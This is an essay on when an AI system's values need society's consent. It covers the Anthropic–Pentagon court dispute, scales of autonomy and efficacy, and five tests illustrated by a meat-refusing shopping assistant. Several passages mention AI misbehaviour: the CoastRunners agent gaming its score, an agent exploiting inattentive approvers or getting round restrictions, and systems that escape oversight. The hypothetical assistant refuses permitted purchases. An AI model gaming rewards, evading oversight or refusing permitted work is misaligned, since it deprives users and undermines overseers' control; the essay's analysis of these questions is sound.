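# When an AI system's values need society's consent: levels of capability and autonomy

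## What are divergent values, capability and autonomy?

An AI system that answers questions or takes actions has to prioritise some considerations over others, and the people it affects will not all agree with its priorities. Often this matters little, since anyone who dislikes one system can use another. But disagreement over Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, reached a court. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In March 2026 Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War), objected on television to a company with a "different policy preference that is baked into the model". According to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, he argued that soldiers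 would end up with ineffective weapons and body armour.

By then the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliged military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. The label followed a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, which ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department held that it may use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck the label down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the department was still "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A second case, before the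 federal appeals court in Washington, was still pending at the time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*.

Lin's remark about vendors describes a product choice, a decision that a buyer or user may properly make alone by taking, changing or leaving a product. That seems right between the department and Anthropic, but the people whom a surveillance system would watch, or who live within range of an autonomous weapon, have no part in the contract. Someone could agree with either side about both uses and still wonder why that side, a private company or a procurement office, should decide them. This raises the question of whether a system's values need the agreement of its maker, its buyer, or everyone who must live with what it does.

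### What it means for a system to have values

A system's values, as the term is used here, are the priorities its behaviour shows when two considerations conflict. A system does not need a mind to have values in this sense. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes Waymo's self-driving cars as balancing safety, speed and passenger comfort. How long a car waits before turning across traffic reflects some ranking of the three. An observer could work out that ranking by watching the car at a few thousand junctions, without any theory of what, if anything, it experiences. The paper takes the same view of agency, pointing out that a robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

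A model's statements about itself are a poor guide to either question. Michael's interview also touched on whether Claude is anxious or has a soul. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models imitate what people say, so a model's claim to be anxious is no evidence of what is happening inside it (Marcus, in *Is the US military actually afraid of Claude?*). Similarly, a model's statement that it values honesty is weak evidence that it does, and a constitution is evidence of what the developer wanted. The model's behavior when honesty has a downside is better evidence of its values.

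Marcus has another objection, which bears more directly on the dispute. He argues that Claude's constitution amounts to a set of built-in guardrails, and that OpenAI's models have guardrails too, though OpenAI builds them differently. If he is right, as seems very likely, the department would still have a model with built-in values after changing vendors, though the values would be different.

Not every bad output reveals a value, though. Language models state falsehoods, and Marcus considers that a serious danger in weapons, whichever company makes the model. A false statement is normally a failure of capability, whereas consistently favoring one consideration over another when the two compete looks more like a priority. The two can overlap, since training that rewards quick answers over checked ones will produce behavior that is both a capability failure and a priority.

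### How values come to diverge

An AI system's values are divergent when some of the people it affects do not share them, whether or not the developer intended those values. Divergence can have quite different causes, which affect what consent could do about it.

Sometimes a developer chooses values that some users reject, as with Claude's constitution. Users can read it, ask Anthropic for its reasons and leave if the reasons do not persuade them. These options depend on the developer being open, because users could not refuse a priority that the developer concealed. The government claimed to fear something similar when it said that it could not trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models, but Lin found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage them.

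In other cases nobody intended the values. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described an agent that they had trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score was a stand-in for racing well, but the agent's behaviour put the score first. People cannot consent beforehand to a priority that no one knows is there, though they might consent to the risk that such priorities exist.

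The remaining possibility is that a system serves its user well and other people badly. A passenger in a hurry may like a car that takes small gaps in traffic, even though this endangers cyclists. A surveillance system may do exactly what the agency running it wants, at the expense of the people it watches. Making a system obey its user more faithfully doesn't reduce this kind of divergence and may make it worse. Markets are also less likely to correct it than other kinds, because the customers who could stop using the system are satisfied with it.

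### Kinds of consent

Individual consent is the agreement of the person who uses a system. It presupposes that the user knows roughly what the system will do and has exit, meaning the ability to avoid the system's values without too much difficulty or expense by using another system or none. Users often lack this knowledge, and without it, clicking "accept" amounts to little consent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what their agents could do, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

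Third-party consent is the agreement of someone who is affected by a system but neither uses it nor has already agreed to its use, like the cyclist. It is occasionally possible to ask each of these people, as a hospital might ask its patients, but not on a public road.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. The best-known version is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. For an autonomous weapon, you would consider which rules you would accept if you did not know whether you would command the weapon or live near its targets. Hypothetical consent is a good way to test reasons, but nobody has actually given it, so nobody can withdraw it. Whoever runs the thought experiment is also liable to conclude that fair-minded people would agree with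 them.

Societal consent is agreement on behalf of everyone affected, through a procedure they can take part in and hold to account. Where people have an equal say in the procedure, directly or through representatives, it is democratic authorisation. Neither requires unanimity, and people who lose a vote remain bound by it. Unlike hypothetical consent, societal consent has actually been given. It should also be revocable, meaning that people can later withdraw it and the withdrawal takes effect. The reason to want such consent is legitimacy, the standing that makes it permissible to hold power over others. Legitimacy is separate from using power well, so a developer could have admirable values and still lack it. Lin's ruling did not supply legitimacy either. It settled what a government may do to a critic, and left open whether Americans would endorse Claude's constitution.

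### Measuring what a system can do and how freely it does it

Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Autonomy is how far it acts without direction or approval from a person. People discussing AI agents tend to conflate the two, partly because the word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI stresses accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf in its definition, while Anthropic stresses a model's control over its own processes and tools.

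Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with the problem by giving each system a profile on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars. On this scale, the "principal" is the person or group that directs the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Everything else |
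| A.1 Restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
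| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

They do not regard full autonomy, the top of this scale, as a goal, because it means the principal has lost control. They think this loss is undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned.

Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it by the system's causal impact within its environment and the kind of environment it is. Causal impact has four levels: observation only, constrained impact (local and temporary effects), intermediate impact (substantial and lasting effects), and comprehensive impact (approaching full control). The environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real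 world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the system moves things itself, and the results may be irreversible.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Two medical systems can both rate E.3 for different reasons. One controls a drug pump and may adjust a patient's dose within a narrow band. Its power is constrained, but its setting is physical. The other suggests diagnoses to doctors, who follow them often enough to permanently change treatment across the hospital. Its power is intermediate, and its setting is mediated. The diagnostic system has far more influence, but a doctor can reject its suggestions, while nobody checks the pump's adjustments before they reach the patient.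 In this rating, the diagnostic system's greater influence and the extra human check cancel out.

Above the row of zeros, each step up or to the right adds exactly one. This regularity is convenient but suspect, because it gives comprehensive control of a simulated world the same rating as the drug pump, E.3. A program that wholly controls a resettable game may affect no third party, so the two are far from equal on questions of consent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the values as rough heuristics and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be added. For chatbots, scale is the most important omission, since the rating is the same whether a system talks to a hundred people or a hundred million.

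The columns also leave a gap between mediated and physical. To show why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. The adviser is clearly mediated. The trader is not mediated by their definition, because it needs no human intermediary, but it is not quite physical either, because it handles no tangible objects. Much of what current agents do with software, bank accounts and other people's servers falls into this gap. Treating it as physical is probably safer, because what matters is the lack of a human check.

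They also sketch a way to score the rows using empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can determine what it will later sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value near 0 means the agent can only watch, anything below 0.33 counts as constrained, and comprehensive impact begins at 0.67. The columns are still needed because empowerment measures control but not importance, so an agent in complete control of a trivial environment would score close to 1.

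Goal complexity and generality cover most of what people ordinarily mean by capability. The goal complexity scale runs from no goal (GC.0), through a single goal pursued directly (GC.1) and a goal broken into subgoals (GC.3), to a system that generates its own goals and interprets vague instructions (GC.5). Generality runs from one task (G.1) to the whole range of human cognitive tasks (G.5). Complex goals leave more room for value judgments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the examples of turning off a light and choosing an interest rate for a national economy. There is little to disagree about with the light, but choosing the interest rate requires someone to decide how to trade off unemployment against inflation.

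Their four worked profiles show how far the dimensions come apart. AlphaGo is Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

The two language models are old, and their successors would presumably rate higher, but the comparison is still useful. AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its autonomy matters to hardly anyone outside Go tournaments. The Waymo car has the most autonomy and efficacy of the four systems, but less generality than either chatbot.

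### Autonomy as a design decision

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems as they are, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

They illustrate every level with the same agent, model, tools, computer and request. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent offers search terms or completes a line of code. As a collaborator, the user splits the plan with the agent, edits its work freely and can take over at any point. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and asks for changes but cannot take over, and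 the agent does most of the planning and execution. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. As an observer, the user receives a finished report and can read the activity logs or press an emergency off-switch. An observer still has more control than the principal has at A.5, so the highest levels of the two scales are not equivalent.

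Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. They also imagine an agent with very little capability but great autonomy. Its only tool is a calculator, and it runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision.

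Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, turn the distinction between capability and permission into a procedure for the company in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling on what it may do. They then decide how much to allow, given the possible impact, whether the agent's actions are reversible and who will answer for them. The paper compares agents to employees, who often need approval for things they could do alone. An agent that commits changes to a code repository can have more freedom than one that sends commands to a chemical process, because engineers can undo mistakes in the code. The key step is deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company does this with its own questionnaires, which is sensible corporate practice but doesn't include the people who live next to the chemical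 plant.

The separation between capability and autonomy has limits, some of which Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Approvers get bored and start approving everything, and a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved. An agent that can earn money after one click of approval also carries much the same risk as one that needs no click. Feng and colleagues raise this point against company safety policies that base their risk thresholds on what an agent completes alone. Finally, the designer can set a system's autonomy only while the system stays within the design. If a system can get round its restrictions, its autonomy depends partly on its capability.

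### Four levels of system

It helps to have a shorter list than these scales provide, and four levels will do.

Narrow tools do one job, or a few closely related ones, that people have defined in advance. Examples include AlphaGo and a program that predicts when a machine will need repair.

Persuasive assistants talk about many subjects and affect the world mainly through the people who listen to them, so they belong in the mediated column of the efficacy matrix. ChatGPT-3.5, at E.2, was an early and fairly weak example.

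Agents holding resources have money, accounts, credentials or machinery that they use without asking permission at each step. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, this is roughly an autonomy level of A.3 or A.4 and an efficacy level of E.3 or higher.

Systems beyond oversight are those that people can no longer effectively monitor, correct or shut down, even if they were designed to allow it. They correspond to A.5 combined with high efficacy, and none of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile comes close.

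This ordering is for discussion and is not a measured scale. No test assigns a system to a level, the steps are not equal, and the order alone does not establish that consent matters more at each step than at the one before. Some systems fit badly. A Waymo car is a narrow tool in terms of its generality, but much closer to an agent holding resources in terms of what it does in traffic. The same model can also appear at more than one level because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress, a model's profile changes with the tools and environment people give it. Claude is an assistant when it explains a maintenance manual to a soldier and an agent holding resources when it has the credentials to order the spare parts, even though its constitution is the same in both cases.

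## When is a difference in values more than a product choice?

Holding a vote on whether Claude is too squeamish would be odd, but holding one on a surveillance system would be much less odd. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling such cases apart. Four depend on whether users can leave, whether the system affects people who never agreed to it, whether it gives someone a new kind of power, and whether it shapes society's main institutions. A fifth, whether people could later withdraw their agreement, identifies some cases that the other four miss.

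### Exit

Under the exit test, a system's values remain a product choice as long as people who dislike them can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal AI assistant that will not let its user buy meat because its built-in rules forbid it. They use the example to examine an argument that everyone affected by an AI's rules, rather than ethics experts, should decide them, because rules that people had no say in would coerce them illegitimately.

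The argument first requires that an AI's rules can coerce people. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish coercion from authority. A teacher with authority can give pupils a reason to do something by telling them to do it, whereas someone with coercive power restricts what other people are free to do. The shopping assistant won't order the sausages, but it doesn't tell anyone to become a vegetarian, so a complaint about it is most naturally about coercion. The coercer would be whoever chose the rules, and the assistant would be the means. Steingrüber and Baum do not think it matters that this coercion is indirect. A man who limits what his partner can do with her bank account coerces her, even if she deals only with the bank.

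Steingrüber and Baum doubt this step because it shows only that the assistant could coerce someone. Whether it actually does depends on the circumstances. A user who can open a different assistant, or walk to the butcher, is as free to buy meat as before. Steingrüber and Baum compare this user to someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, or whose bowling club has a dress code. But the user may lose that freedom if the assistant becomes the standard way to shop, either because the law requires it or because shops stop serving people in other ways.

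The next step in the argument is that such coercion would be unjustified. This rests on the claims that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, and that nobody is certain enough about ethics to justify it by proving the assistant's rules correct. Reasonable people disagree about meat, about how to weigh moral reasons against law and good manners, and about whether these questions have right answers at all. Steingrüber and Baum notice that such uncertainty could also undermine the claim that coercion is wrong. They suggest that uncertainty may not be spread evenly, and that a person could be fairly confident about coercion while remaining unsure about meat. This seems a good answer, because people on both sides of the argument about meat would object to someone locking them out of the shop.

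Their other doubt is harder to answer. Some philosophers have designed rules for how to act when you do not know which moval view is right. Under one rule, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", you score each option under each moral view, weight the scores by how likely you think each view is, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that buying meat is seriously wrong (a score of −100) and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless and pleasant (+5). Buying meat has an expected score of −5.5, while refusing scores 0 on both views. Under this rule the developer should refuse, even though they think meat is very probably fine.

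If this calculation justifies the assistant's refusal, then using the assistant to coerce people might be justified even without their consent. Defenders of the coercion argument could reply that the calculation may give the developer a reason to avoid meat, but it does not explain why the developer's numbers should determine what other people eat.

Having several companies to choose from doesn't satisfy the exit test if their assistants all share the same values. A shopper choosing among five assistants that all refuse to buy meat is no freer than a shopper with only one. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against overly uniform values as well as against monopolies. The test also needs to specify how difficult leaving can be before it stops being a real option. Lazar (2022) observes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people can give up digital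 services altogether, but would have to sacrifice so much that this is not a reasonable alternative. Deciding how much inconvenience it is reasonable to expect of people is itself a value judgment, and a company that wants to keep its customers is badly placed to make it.

Even with these repairs, the test considers only people who use the system or might want to. It gives no protection to anyone else.

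### People who never agreed

The owner of a self-driving car signs forms accepting its risks, but a pedestrian it hits never agreed to them. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, thinks the public accepts this arrangement out of habit, having long given technology the benefit of the doubt. Lazar argues that consent only works if the person giving it has the authority to do so, and nobody has the authority to accept harms on a stranger's behalf, so the owner's signature cannot cover the pedestrian. In Lazar's own example, the data one person shares with an online platform allows the company to draw conclusions about people who shared nothing.

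Green admits that asking every third party for consent would be impractical. He proposes instead that government and the public consider the question together, with elected officials looking after the public's interests as they do in education or foreign policy. He argues that society's consent is needed because third parties have not consented individually.

The obvious objection is that almost everything people do affects others without their consent. Driving an ordinary car endangers pedestrians, and even putting a flowerpot on a balcony endangers them very slightly. If every risk to a third party needed society's agreement, people would need permission for almost everything they do. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If breaking my leg violates my rights, how small must the chance of breaking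 it be before you may expose me to it without asking?

According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a fixed cut-off for acceptable risk, and it would be implausible to set one without considering the benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of injuring a passer-by is acceptable for getting an ambulance to a patient, but perhaps too high for a stunt.

*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) argues that an ethics based on rights has to count the rights of people who impose risks as well as those of the people they endanger. Nozick thought that a society may forbid an epileptic to drive, but should then compensate him for the disadvantage. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has suggested a way to balance the claims of both groups. He holds that people have a right against others exposing them to risk, but that others may override it if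 the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Hansson's proposal gives sensible results for cars. A pedestrian who also takes taxis and eats food delivered by lorry has reason to accept the risk of ordinary traffic, which follows rules that apply to everyone. A self-driving car could belong to the same system, as long as it doesn't endanger cyclists to save its passengers a few minutes. But the people a surveillance system watches may bear all of its risks and get nothing from it.

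The proposal assumes that someone can estimate the risk, which is often difficult with a new technology. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that when experts state a probability, the possibility that they are wrong may be the larger part of the risk for everyone else. Taking that possibility into account is not irrational.

Victims can also be impossible to identify. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 people. One causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. Another raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so researchers can detect the harm but cannot tell which patients owe their illness to the chemical. The last raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase that researchers cannot distinguish from chance. Hansson rejects the view that an undetectable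 effect need not concern anyone.

An AI system that slightly changes many people's behaviour might do harm of this last kind. The victims could not sue or even complain, because they would not know they were victims. That is a reason to have some procedure for considering their interests beforehand.

The third-party test is more plausible as a requirement about who judges the risk to bystanders, and it should not require society's consent for every effect on them. People need not consent individually to a risk that is part of a fair system that benefits them. But the developer has an interest in concluding that a risk meets this condition, so its word should not be enough. Society has already made that judgment for ordinary cars through traffic laws and licensing, but not yet for many uses of AI.

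### Power over other people

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people hoped that smartphone apps could help trace the contacts of anyone infected. The apps seemed likely to work best alongside human contact tracers, with some loss of privacy. But to work properly on most phones, they had to use a protocol that Google and Apple had developed, and the companies chose a decentralised design that could not support human tracers. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) finds it deeply counterintuitive that the companies had the authority to balance privacy against public health, whether or not they struck the right balance, when democratic countries have public health authorities to do this.

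The exit and third-party tests do not quite capture this complaint, which would remain even if everyone had a choice of phones and the apps harmed nobody. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) analyse it with three questions from Lazar's work: who holds power, how they use it and for what ends. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how someone uses power, and a good cause concerns the ends. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that legitimacy is about who may hold power, and that neither how it is used nor its ends determine this.

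Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is bad with money. You care about him, have an excellent investment record, and would manage his finances much better than he does, but you are still not entitled to take them over. They accept that good ends can sometimes justify the use of illegitimate power. The apartheid government in South Africa was illegitimate, but it was right to enforce the law against murder. Enforcing that law did not make the government legitimate, and South Africans still had reason to demand a different one.

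One could object that your friend's finances are his own business, whereas some decisions, such as how the tracing apps would work, belong to nobody in particular and somebody has to make them. If competence does not determine who should decide, it isn't obvious what does, and some philosophers think that the ability to produce good results is enough. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that people who decide for others stand above them, however well they decide. Equal influence over who decides, and within what limits, removes that inequality. This explains why people could have a complaint against Google and Apple even if the companies' design was the best one. It does not show that the complaint was serious enough to outweigh a good result, but Stone and Mittelstadt's argument does not depend on that.

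Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against inferring legitimacy from popularity. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until it learned what the companies had been doing. They expect similar mistakes about automated systems, because people rarely re-examine something that has become part of daily life and because a computer's decisions look objective. A shopping assistant with millions of contented users may therefore have very little legitimacy in deciding what they eat.

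The argument applies to AI only when using it creates power that nobody has yet authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that many existing powers are already legitimate. Laws passed by elected legislatures allow insurers to set premiums and employers to hire and fire, and using software to do so does not necessarily require further permission. They think automation creates a new power relation, which needs its own legitimacy, when it changes either the parties or the power. For example, an outside company that designs a system for a public office may end up making policy that nobody authorised it to make. The system may also let an official who already had power make substantially different decisions.

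In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he claims that AI creates no new need for legitimacy, since institutions use it within systems that were already coercive, or in ways that do not make coercion more pervasive. A tax office, for instance, could demand money from people before it bought any software. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that even if coercion is no greater than before, the old authorisation does not cover the power if a different party now exercises it or its nature has changed.

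Their answer works better in some cases than in others. If a change of parties always required fresh authorisation, the tax office would need it whenever it switched software suppliers. That is absurd if the supplier only calculates what the law prescribes, but less absurd if the supplier decides how many innocent taxpayers the office should investigate for each fraud it catches. Himmelreich's claim is also weak where automation strengthens an old power. In Lazar's example, a leased car stops working as soon as the driver misses a payment. The lender could always try to collect the debt, but the process was unreliable. Making the penalty certain gives it more weight, just as making it harsher would.

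Lazar suggests three ways to measure how much a power relation matters. Its degree is how strongly one party can affect another, its scope is how much of the other's life it covers, and its concentration is how many people are subject to the same holder. Power can be high on one measure and low on another. Someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has very little power over any individual, but could decide an election in an evenly divided country. A company may also have power over people who are free to leave. When an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity, Lazar sees the developer as governing its users by removing an option, even if the refusal also helps align the model with human values. The developer of the meat-refusing assistant would be governing its users in a similar way.

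In a sense, then, practically every product raises a question of legitimacy, but some of these questions are easy to answer. Lazar points out that if one person loves another who does not love them back, the second has power over the first, but nobody thinks this requires a public procedure, because whom we love is our own affair.

Stone and Mittelstadt likewise think that the method should fit the kind of power, and that the burden of the method matters. Individual consent may be enough in some cases, while others need reasons that everyone could accept, or democratic authorisation. They doubt that consent can do much to legitimise high-stakes automated decisions, which people often neither understand nor choose. Some systems may be better abolished than made legitimate. Where the user's consent is enough, the values remain a product choice, even if the power test has identified a real question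 about legitimacy.

### Society's main institutions

While the power test starts with a relation between people, John Rawls, who devised the veil of ignorance, started with institutions. He held that special principles of justice apply to the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution, forms of property, economy and the family. Outside it, people are relatively free to pursue their own aims, so a church or a chess club need not justify its values to everyone.

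Gabriel (2022) extends this account to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the basic structure consists of interactions between people and technologies, and that AI increasingly shapes how its institutions work. Courts use it to help decide who gets bail, welfare offices to decide who is eligible for support, and banks to decide who gets a loan. AI also changes these practices. If a bank's model labels a borrower risky and the bank charges more as a result, the borrower becomes more likely to default.

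Gabriel gives two reasons why Rawls's principles apply to an institution, and claims that both now apply to AI systems of this kind. The first is the institution's role in maintaining what Rawls called background justice. A long series of individually fair transactions can leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer them. Institutions that distribute credit or welfare can prevent this or make it worse. The second is the institution's "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life.

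If the principles do apply, people must be able to know how such a system affects them and to accept the reasons for using it, despite their different moral and religious beliefs. An organisation could not justify the system by its private goals alone. Gabriel infers that developers and deployers have a duty to test their systems beforehand and explain in ordinary language how they perform, so that the public can debate them. He also derives requirements about basic liberties, equal opportunity and the position of the worst off, so public justification is only part of what he thinks justice requires.

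It is hard to say which systems belong to the basic structure. Gabriel is less sure about search engines and recommendation systems than about courts and banks. These systems probably have profound effects, since they influence what people believe and want, but he thinks it is unclear whether they help maintain background justice. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, though he thought justice restricted how they could operate. Gabriel suggests that the demand for public justification may extend further than Rawls's other principles. He cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that citizens are entitled to influence decisions about a technology simply because its impact is large enough.

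Requiring public justification might leave too little room for private experiment. A small company with an unusual product, or a religious group that wants an assistant with its own values, should not have to persuade the whole country first. Gabriel replies that narrowing the range of things that need public justification does not always make people freer, because individual freedom also depends on regulating practices that could interfere with it. He sees the requirement as a limit on imposing technology unjustly, not on personal freedom. This is a good answer for systems that people cannot avoid, but it does much less to justify interfering with the religious group, whose assistant imposes nothing on anyone else. Winner's condition about the size of the impact should exempt the group anyway.

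People who agree on basic principles can still disagree about details. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Rawls meant his standard of public reasons for constitutional essentials and did not expect it to settle most political questions. The standard might rule out a national shopping system that excludes meat because its founder's religion forbids it, but it is unlikely to determine exactly how such a system should weigh price, health and the climate. They accept that public reasons may be adequate where AI has become part of the basic structure, but expect such reasons to be insufficient in many other cases.

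Public justification is also only hypothetical consent, so nobody gets a chance to refuse. For the basic-structure test to require societal consent, it needs something like Winner's claim that citizens are entitled to take part.

### Whether people can change their minds

The last test is whether people can revoke their consent. Consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, and withdrawing it can make the act wrong again. Lazar argues that the same is true when a community authorises someone to hold power over it. People therefore need to know whether an authorisation still stands. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer process to choose a hundred special constables to enforce its litter laws, and keeps no record of whom it chose. None of the constables can show that they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any. The residents would also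 find it hard to dismiss constables they could not identify.

One argument for the test is that continuing power over people needs their continuing permission. If their refusal would change nothing, the power no longer depends on their permission, even if they gave it willingly at the start. So a system whose effects would continue even if people later refused it calls for more care beforehand than one they can turn off.

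But many legitimate decisions are irreversible. A patient cannot take back her consent to an amputation afterwards, and a valley stays flooded even if the voters who approved the dam regret it. If consent always had to be revocable, no one could consent to anything permanent. One reply is that surgery is a single act, after which the surgeon has no further power over the patient. Consent to an act needs to be valid only when the act takes place, while consent to being ruled has to last as long as the rule does.

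The dam is harder to explain away because it affects people who never voted for it, including those born later. It seems best to treat revocability as a matter of degree, so that the harder a decision is to undo and the more people it affects, the stronger the agreement it needs in advance. The extreme case is a permanent loss of human control, where it is doubtful that any agreement could be strong enough.

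Revocability is a society's ability to shut a service down, whereas exit is an individual's ability to leave it. A user can leave a service that her society cannot shut down. A society may also be able to end a service that no individual can avoid, such as a compulsory tax system that parliament could replace next year.

### The shopping assistant under five tests

The original shopping assistant is one of many. It helps a single user, sends no data to anyone, orders groceries only on request and disappears when the user deletes it. Its dislike of meat is a product choice under all five tests. The table shows the result of changing one fact at a time. "Yes" means that the test calls for more than a product choice.

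| Change | Exit | Third parties | Power | Main institutions | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly | No | No |
| It becomes the standard way to shop | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Probably | No |
| It sells data that reveal relatives' health | No | Yes | Somewhat | Only if insurers or others rely on the data | No |
| It controls the user's bank card | No | No | Yes, but the user's consent is enough | No | No |
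| Its developer releases it for anyone to copy | No | No | Hardly | No | Yes |

Suppose first that most shops accept orders only through the assistant. Users can no longer buy meat without great trouble, so the exit test gives a clear result. The developer has power over a whole population's diet, and access to food is probably important enough to count as part of the basic structure.

The third-party result depends on how you view the butchers, who lose their customers without having agreed to anything. Traders ordinarily accept the risk of losing customers to competitors as part of a system that also benefits them. But that defence assumes that customers choose freely, which they do not here, so the exit problem creates a third-party problem. If a regulator could make the shops reopen their other channels next month, the arrangement would still be revocable. That would make it less worrying,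 but would not excuse the developer for having imposed it.

Now suppose the assistant has few users, and any of them can leave, but it sells their purchase histories. An insurer uses the data to guess which of the users' relatives have a hereditary illness. The assistant still passes the exit test, because users can delete it and the relatives never had it. The relatives bear a risk, get nothing in return and had no part in the bargain, so they have a much stronger case for public rules than the butchers do. The objectionable priority is the developer's preference for income over the relatives' privacy, so the rules would not need to cover the assistant's views on food.

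Giving the assistant the user's bank card makes the most difference to the power test. Before, it only declined to help with buying meat, but now it can block the payment when the user goes to the butcher in person. This is close to Steingrüber and Baum's bank account example. Yet if the user wanted help keeping to a vegetarian diet and can take the card back at any time, the user's own consent is the appropriate way to make this new and considerable power legitimate, and society has nothing to authorise. The result would be different if the card belonged to a couple and only one of them had agreed.

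In the final version, the developer publishes the assistant's code and model so that anyone can run a copy. Users can still delete their own copies, and there are plenty of alternatives, but no court or parliament could recall the copies already in circulation. This version fails the revocability test, but it seems wrong to follow the test here. A vegetarian cookbook would be just as hard to recall, and nobody thinks society should authorise cookbooks. Irreversibility matters more when it makes another problem permanent. If the published assistant also leaked relatives' medical secrets, nobody could later stop the copies from doing so.

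The remedies can also conflict. The easiest way to restore users' ability to switch assistants is to encourage rivals with different values, as Steingrüber and Baum suggest. One of these rivals might buy anything its user asks for, including the meat of endangered animals. Shoppers would have more freedom than before, but the rival would do more damage, possibly irreversible, to what other people care about. Competition tends to give customers what they want, so it can't be relied on to protect people who aren't customers.

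The rival also shows that we need to examine obeying as well as refusing. An assistant that buys ordinary beef whenever its user asks affects third parties, even though it may seem neutral, because raising cattle produces greenhouse gases that harm people who never agreed to it. Vegetarians would add that the animals did not agree either. On the third-party test, the obedient assistant could easily do worse than the one that refuses.

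## Can a narrow tool raise a consent problem?

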